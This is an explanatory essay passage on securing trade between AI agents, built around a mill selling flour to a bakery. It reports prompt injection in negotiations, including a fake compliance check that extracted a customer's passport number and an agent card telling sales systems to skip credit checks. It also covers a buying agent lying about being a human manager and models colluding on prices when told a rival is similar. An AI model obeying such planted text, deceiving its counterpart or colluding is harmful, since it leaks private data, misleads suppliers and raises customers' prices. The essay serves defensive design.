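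The mill's agent also has to avoid following instructions in the text it is checking. Liu planted instructions in the opponent's messages, and the 17 models followed them in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained one. One message posed as an "automated compliance check" and asked for a customer's passport number and home address, and Google's Gemma-4-12B supplied both. A job title, a company description or the "provider" line on an agent's card could carry the same kind of instruction, even if the card is signed, because the other side writes those too.

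The mill should therefore treat everything in an identity field as data. Ordinary software can copy out the company number, compare it with the register and give the sales agent a result such as "match" or "no match", without showing it the rest of the text. The credit cap should also be in software that the agent cannot override. In Liu's test of one model, a check in the code removed nearly all unauthorised agreements, while adding a list of duties to the instructions made no significant difference. The check did not read messages, so it did not stop the agent from revealing secrets.

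*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes a standard form for messages that agents exchange through Google's Agent2Agent protocol. Each message is an offer, an acceptance or a rejection with required fields, and an acceptance must identify the offer it accepts. Software between the agents checks each message and sends back any that breaks the rules, for instance by changing an agreed deadline. In trials with two Llama models and 30 negotiations per condition, the forms raised the agreement rate to 100%, from between 93% and 97% in ordinary conversation. The checks also made the outcomes more consistent.

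But the software checks only whether a message follows the rules, not whether it is true, so it would pass a correctly completed field that named a purchasing manager who did not exist. Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which each bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it. One model's winning bid did so in all 30 trials and the other's in only one, although the item went to the right bidder every time.

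### One order from first message to payment

Suppose the miller has given her sales agent three rules. It may give a new customer up to £1,000 of credit, it needs a person's confirmation for any order above £1,000, and it must refer any false statement to her.

1. An agent at Hill Street Bakery Ltd asks for 200 sacks of flour at £17.50 each, or £3,500 in total, with thirty days to pay. It signs as "Anna, Purchasing". Its card describes the company as "human-managed" and adds that sales systems should grant credit without further checks. The mill's software copies the company's name and number and stores the rest in a log that the sales agent does not read.
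2. The register shows an active company with one director. A credential from an approved issuer links the sender's key to that company, so the mill knows whom it would invoice.
3. The mill's agent asks whether the sender can commit the bakery to £3,500. "Anna" replies that she is the purchasing manager and has checked the order herself, but provides no signed authority. The mill's agent records the authority as unconfirmed.
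4. The bakery is a new customer and offers no deposit or insurance. The mill could therefore risk £1,000 on credit, and the other £2,500 would have to go into escrow or arrive before delivery.
5. The order still needs a person's confirmation. The mill's agent ignores the telephone number in Anna's email and has a clerk call the one on the bakery's public website. The clerk reads out the quantity, price and delivery date. The director says that there is no Anna, that an AI agent does the buying, and that he wanted 40 sacks.
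6. The mill's agent stops and refers the matter to the miller. She could refuse to deal with the bakery, but decides to sell it 40 sacks for £700, payable on delivery. She also asks the director to remove the invented name from the emails.
7. The mill's agent sends a signed offer with a reference number, the terms and the mill's bank details. The director signs an acceptance that quotes the number.
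8. On the day of delivery, the bakery's agent receives an email with new bank details for the mill. The email lacks the mill's signature, so the agent ignores it and pays £700 into the account named in the offer.

If the mill had believed Anna, it would have delivered 160 unwanted sacks worth £2,800 and probably had to argue about who should pay for them. The bakery lost its thirty days' credit because its agent lied, not because it used an agent. If it had ordered 40 sacks and said that an AI was buying them, the £700 order would have been within the mill's limit for new customers.

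The director might instead have confirmed all 200 sacks without listening. The mill's agent could not have detected this, but the company would then owe £3,500 on an order its director had approved. That obligation usually matters more to a supplier than how carefully the director thought about the order. If another AI agent had answered the telephone, the mill would have needed a signature made with a key that only the director could use.

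### Blanket refusals, collusion and shared mistakes

A miller who distrusts AI-run bakeries affects a few local businesses, but if hundreds of mills rent the same AI sales agent, one line in its instructions could make them all refuse credit to such bakeries overnight. A model can also pick up this prejudice in training, without any such instruction. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of one model on invented articles that described people who use AI assistants as either helpful or exploitative. The copies then played a trust game in which they could send up to $10 to a partner, who received triple the amount and could return some of it.

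Some partners had a record of ten fair exchanges. The copies that had read about exploitative users sent $7.30 to such a partner when it was described only as a person, but $3.70 when it was described as a person who used an AI assistant. The copies that had read about helpful users sent about $8.60 to both. Substantial differences remained even when the models were told that a platform had verified the person's record. So paying on time might not be enough for an AI-run bakery to overcome an agent's prejudice, though these partners were people who used AI, not businesses run by it. The mill's owner can check her own agent by sending it pairs of orders that differ only in the statement about who placed them.

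Agents can also cooperate too readily with each other. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected whatever the score.

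For example, suppose two mills each choose a high or a low price. Each earns £300 a day if both charge the high price and £200 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns £400 and the other earns £100. If a mill treats its rival's choice as independent of its own, the low price is better whatever the rival does. But suppose the mill's agent thinks there is a probability *p* that the rival will copy its choice, and that the rival will otherwise charge the low price. The high price then earns an average of 300*p* + 100(1 − *p*), or 100 + 200*p*, pounds a day, while the low price earns £200, so the high price is better whenever *p* is above one half.

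This kind of cooperation is welcome when two agents are sharing a task. Between competing mills, it makes bakeries pay more for flour, even if the agents never discuss prices. Naming the model behind a business could help a supplier trace a shared fault, but it could also show rivals that their agents are likely to make similar decisions. Kundu and colleagues found cooperation much harder to achieve with more than two players, so the danger is probably greatest in a town with only two mills.

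Some models responded even when the similarity scores were random noise, and three cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. A rival could therefore falsely claim to be 95% similar, wait for the mill to raise its price and then undercut it. The mill can protect itself and its customers by keeping information about competitors' models from the agent that sets its prices.

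Similar models also make the same mistakes. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When players earned a reward for matching answers, copies of the same model matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of people. When the reward was for giving different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Telling a model that it was playing a copy of itself changed its written reasoning but had little effect on the results.

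Ballestero and colleagues illustrate the drawback with two firms that use AI agents to screen job applicants, half of whom are highly productive. If one firm's agent concentrates on CVs and the other's on letters, 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If both agents concentrate on the same documents, they misjudge the same people, and the figure is 69%.

A similar problem could weaken checks on orders. If the mill's agent runs on the same model as the bakery's, an order for 200 sacks that looked sensible to one may look sensible to the other. Pairs of different models agreed less often, so checking orders with a different model should help. A fixed rule, such as holding any order more than three times the customer's usual size, avoids the shared judgement.

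### Disclosures written for machines

The mill's agent had to piece together its answer from a register, a credential and a telephone call. A business could instead publish the facts in a standard form for agents to read. In *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law*, Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, makes a general case for such "agentic disclosures" in consumer law. An agent, unlike most people, can read a long document and pick out what matters to its user. Given this ability, Busch prefers that lawmakers require more detail, in a structured form, rather than relax disclosure rules when consumers use agents. Under relaxed rules, a consumer's protection would depend on how well her agent could find the facts elsewhere.

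In the EU, the Digital Services Act already requires certain information in a machine-readable format, and digital product passports will list a product's materials, manufacture and repair options. The passports will become compulsory for various kinds of product between 2026 and 2030.

For an AI-run business, a useful record attached to each order might contain:

- the company's registration number;
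- whether a person or an agent approved this order;
- whether the sender has authority to commit the company to it;
- how to reach a person who can correct or cancel it;
- who checked these statements, and when.

Attaching the record to an order gives the supplier what she needs to know about that order, and reveals less about other orders than publishing a general rule such as "a person reads all orders above £500". A con artist who knows that rule will ask for £499. Scripted opponents in Liu's negotiations likewise took advantage of agents that revealed what they could accept without asking.

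The mill's agent should still treat an unchecked entry as a missing answer. The form also cannot replace a notice written for people. A miller without an agent needs the same facts in a sentence on the order, and a job applicant needs them before the interview begins.
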